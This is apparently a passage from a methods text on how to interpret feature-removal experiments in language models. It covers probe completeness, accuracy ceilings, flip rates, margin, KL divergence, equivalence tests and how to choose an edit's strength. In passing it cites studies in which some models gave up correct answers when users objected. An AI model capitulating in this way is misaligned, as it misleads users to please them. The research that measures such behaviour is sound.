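A removal test uses probes to measure how much of the property the edit removed, and task accuracy to measure how much the edit changed the model's answers. Whether or not accuracy falls, the result can mean different things depending on the probe scores.

### Four possible outcomes

Researchers should decide what counts as full removal before they look at task accuracy. A high completeness score is too strict a standard on its own, because a frozen validation probe can still make confident predictions when those predictions no longer distinguish singular from plural. It helps to also train new linear and MLP probes on the edited vectors and require that their accuracy be no higher than the majority rate. A fall in task accuracy should count only if it is larger than the fall after a random control.

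| Property fully removed? | Accuracy fell? | Explanations that remain open | Tests that can separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the property, or the edit damaged something else, such as a correlated feature | Restore the labels; make a counterfactual edit and check that answers change in the predicted direction; measure the effect on other tasks |
| Yes | No | The model doesn't need the property, or it gets it from another position or rebuilds it later, or the measurement is too coarse | Edit all positions and later layers; measure the margin; calculate the smallest detectable effect |
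| No | Yes | The edit removed a copy that the model uses, or it damaged something else | Compare with random edits that move the vectors equally far; repeat with a more precise method |
| No | No | The model doesn't need the property, or the edit missed the copy that the model uses | Improve the edit and repeat the test |

If an edit removes only part of a feature, accuracy falls, and the controls rule out general damage, then the model uses at least some of what the edit removed. Removing the whole feature might have had a larger effect. If accuracy doesn't fall, we can conclude almost nothing about whether the model uses the feature, because it could be using the part that remains.

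Even when a feature is completely removed, a large fall in task accuracy isn't conclusive evidence that the model used it. Kumar and colleagues removed a property that their classifiers had never used, and accuracy still dropped to chance. For such cases, Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides an edit's effect on the target task by the sum of its effects on that task and a set of control tasks. If removing grammatical number lowers agreement accuracy by 20 points and accuracy on an unrelated task by 5, specificity is 20/25, or 0.8. The score depends heavily on the choice of control tasks, and a control task that also requires number would lower it unfairly.

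An interchange test can show an effect even when removal changes nothing. Researchers take the vector for a plural sentence and replace the part along the probe's directions with the matching part from a singular sentence's vector. If the model's answer becomes singular, those directions affect its output. Removal may change nothing because a weaker second copy of the information is enough to keep the answer right when the first copy is missing, but not when the first copy is changed to singular.

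### The largest change each edit can cause

In the test sentences that Canby and colleagues used, 69.8% of the subjects were singular, and BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time before any edit. The values in the table below are calculated from those two figures, not measured, and assume that BERT chooses between the two verb forms using only the subject's number.

| Edit | What the model does afterwards | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in percentage points |
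|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reversal | Switches every answer | 1.38% | 97.2 |
| Perfect removal | Guesses evenly | 50% | 48.6 |
| Perfect removal | Always answers singular | 69.8% | 28.8 |
| Perfect removal | Always answers plural | 30.2% | 68.4 |

A 20-point fall in accuracy would be 21% of the largest fall a reversal could cause. For a removal, it would be 41% of the largest possible fall if the model then guesses evenly between singular and plural, and 69% if it always answers singular. Raw changes from removals and reversals are therefore not comparable, and a method shouldn't get credit for a bigger effect that comes only from reversing the property.

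Researchers can easily reduce the uncertainty about how the model behaves after a removal by testing on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. Guessing singular or plural with equal probability then gives 50% accuracy, and so does always giving the same answer. Researchers can also report accuracy separately for singular and plural subjects. Guessing gives 50% on each, while always answering singular gives 100% on singular subjects and 0% on plural ones.

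Dividing by the original accuracy doesn't account for the accuracy a model would have without the property. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after an edit to performance before it. An edit that removed all of BERT's information about grammatical number would score 0.49 if BERT then guessed singular and plural equally often, but 0.29 if it always answered singular. Subtracting the accuracy expected without that information from both performance figures before dividing would raise each score to 1.

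Researchers can't make that correction when they don't know how accurate the model should be without the property. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, BERT still predicted 4.67% of hidden words correctly after an edit that had apparently emptied the vector. This gives a floor for accuracy when BERT loses everything in the vector, but not when it loses only part of speech, because the rest of the sentence still helps it guess the word. For such properties, researchers can compare edits on the same task, but can't tell what share of the possible effect any of them achieved.

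### Accuracy, flips, margin and KL divergence

Accuracy is only one way to measure how an edit changes a model's output. Each of the common measures can miss something important:

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy change | Accuracy before the edit minus accuracy after it | Errors and corrections that cancel out, and shifts too small to change an answer |
| Answer flip rate | Share of examples on which the answer changes | Whether the new answers are better or worse, and shifts too small to change an answer |
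| Change in margin | Change in the right answer's score minus its rival's | What happens to all other words, and whether the answer changed |
| KL divergence | How far the probabilities of all words moved | Which words gained, and whether they matter for the task |

Suppose an edit lowers the margin by 3 on each of two sentences, and the model chooses between only two words:

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of the right word before | Probability after | Answer flips? | KL divergence |
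|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | No | 0.005 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | Yes | 1.01 |

The edit had the same effect on the scores both times, but only the margin shows it. A model that starts out very confident can therefore seem unaffected when judged by the other three measures. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this as a reason why removing features flipped none of Gemma's answers in two of their twelve groups of statements.

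The margin should be measured for the right answer, with its sign, because its average size without the sign can hide changes in the answers. In the same study, that average stayed between 1.7 and 2.8 however many features the researchers removed, even when 31% of the answers had flipped, because Gemma favored its new answers by about as much as its old ones.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change, because new errors and corrections cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with versions compressed to use less memory, in 1,707 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Accuracy would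 hide offsetting changes in the same way after a feature is removed, although the paper tested compression rather than removal.

A flip rate would reveal such changes, but it counts corrections and capitulations alike. Huang and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of how eleven models respond when a user objects to an answer. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. It is better to report changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, as Tiwari and colleagues did for Gemma.

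KL divergence can reveal effects that barely change accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT while the word to be predicted was hidden, accuracy fell by about a point. The KL divergence was 0.06 for phrase starts and 0.13 for phrase ends, about three times the values for the random controls (0.02 and 0.04, respectively). This strengthens the case that BERT slightly uses phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word. But KL divergence would also rise if probability moved from "opens" to "unlocks", even though grammatical number is unchanged, so it can't replace a measure tied to the task.

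Accuracy also depends on how researchers extract answers from a model's responses. Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in responses to maths problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An edit that changes how a model formats its answers could produce a similar shift. For free-text answers, researchers should check whether the edit changed the share of responses from which no answer could be extracted.

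### Reporting a null result

A test that finds no significant fall in accuracy may have been too small to detect one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to support a claim that an effect is negligible. Researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, for example 3 percentage points. They run two one-sided tests, one to reject a fall of 3 points or more and the other to reject a rise of 3 points or more. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3 points.

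This procedure can't show that the effect is exactly zero, and a statistically significant effect may still be negligible. Canby and colleagues' test set had about 305,000 sentences. If an edit changed whether the answer was right on 1% of them, a net change in accuracy of only 0.04 percentage points would be statistically significant, although it is far less than 1% of the change that a perfect removal could cause.

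The threshold should come from what matters in the application. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better" at a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, and treats anything smaller as too small to matter. For a removal test, a reasonable threshold might be a tenth of the largest possible fall in accuracy. For agreement, that is about 3 points if the largest fall leaves the model always answering singular.

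Researchers should set the threshold before they see the results, because almost anything counts as equivalent if the threshold is generous enough. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of assigning tokens to the specialised parts of a language model. Five of ten pairs counted as equivalent with a threshold of 0.02 on the model's loss, and all ten did with 0.03. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no threshold declared in advance for any of them.

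If no threshold was set in advance, a paper can still report how large an effect the data rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest threshold that its results would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also gives the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The paper calls a result inconclusive rather than null when the test could rule out only large effects.

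Applied to the two null results in Aamir and Bin Adil's study of capitulation, with standard errors estimated from the width of their intervals, these calculations give the following figures in percentage points:

| Model | Change in flip rate | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect | Smallest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −2.1 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B | +1.4 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

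With a threshold of 5 points, Llama's result would count as equivalent to no effect and Qwen 1.5B's would be inconclusive. If removal had lowered Qwen 1.5B's flip rate by 4.8 points, as it appeared to in Qwen 7B, a test of this precision would have missed it about a third of the time.

The number of examples needed depends on how often the edit changes whether an answer is right. If this happens on a share p of the examples and the threshold is m, an equivalence test needs about

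n = p × (2.93/m)²

examples to have an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero. With p = 0.1 and m = 0.02, that is about 2,140 examples. With only 50 examples, the smallest workable threshold is about 13 points. Singh uses a similar formula with 2.49 instead of 2.93, but this applies the calculation for a single one-sided test. Both tests have to succeed, so by Lakens's method Singh's sample sizes give only about a 60% chance of success.

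The difference between the removal's effect and the random control's effect needs its own confidence interval, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when the two are too close to tell apart. Researchers should run both edits on the same examples and calculate an interval for the average per-example difference. They should also repeat this with several random draws. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so Aamir and Bin Adil resampled whole questions to calculate their intervals.

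When the control lowers task accuracy as much as the removal does, Elazar and colleagues conclude only that there is "no evidence" that the model uses the property. They rightly don't make the stronger claim that the model ignores it.

A null result also needs a positive control, which is an edit known to change the output, made with the same software and measured in the same way. Without one, a programming error that leaves the vectors unedited could be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't use the property. For an experiment on BERT's last layer, reversing the subject's grammatical number would work well, since it changes nearly every verb. Aamir and Bin Adil's positive control tested whether their method could find a direction, but not whether removing one could change the model's answers, so it supports their failed probe scores better than the null result of their removal experiment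 in Llama 8B.

### Choosing the strength of the edit

Most editing methods have a strength setting, such as the number of directions to remove. Researchers who choose the setting that lowers task accuracy most will tend to choose one that damages the model, as the results for Canby and colleagues' gradient attacks suggest.

Choosing the largest effect also exaggerates chance differences. Canby and colleagues tried 29 strengths for each gradient attack. If none of the 29 edits had any effect and each estimate had an independent error of about 2 points, the largest apparent fall in accuracy would average about 4 points. In practice the errors would be less independent, because every strength uses the same sentences, but choosing the largest fall would still tend to overstate the effect.

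Canby and colleagues instead propose choosing the edit strength with the highest reliability, as measured by the validation probes. This method doesn't use the model's answers, so it can't bias the choice towards a large effect or a null result. For removals, where completeness is hard to interpret, researchers could choose the weakest edit that leaves new probes no better than the majority rate. Either way, they should choose the strength on one set of examples and measure task accuracy on another.

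Researchers have to choose a method separately for each model. At its best setting in the last layer, INLP's reliability was 0.11 in GPT-2, 0.46 in BERT and 0.84 in Pythia-1.4B. AlterRep scored 0.84 in BERT but 0.43 in GPT-2. If a researcher applied the same method to two of these models and found an effect in only one, the difference could be due to the edit rather than to how the models use the property.

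The main result should come from the chosen strength, but a graph of all strengths makes that result easier to judge. The graph should show completeness, selectivity, task accuracy and the effect of a random control that moves the vectors equally far. If accuracy falls as completeness rises and the control has little effect, the model probably uses the property. If accuracy only starts to fall once completeness has levelled off, damage is a more likely explanation, though changing the output may also take a larger change to the vectors than changing the probe's score does.

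Testing a removal at only one strength can be misleading, even if that strength is high. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, the largest removal flipped only about a third as many answers as a smaller one.
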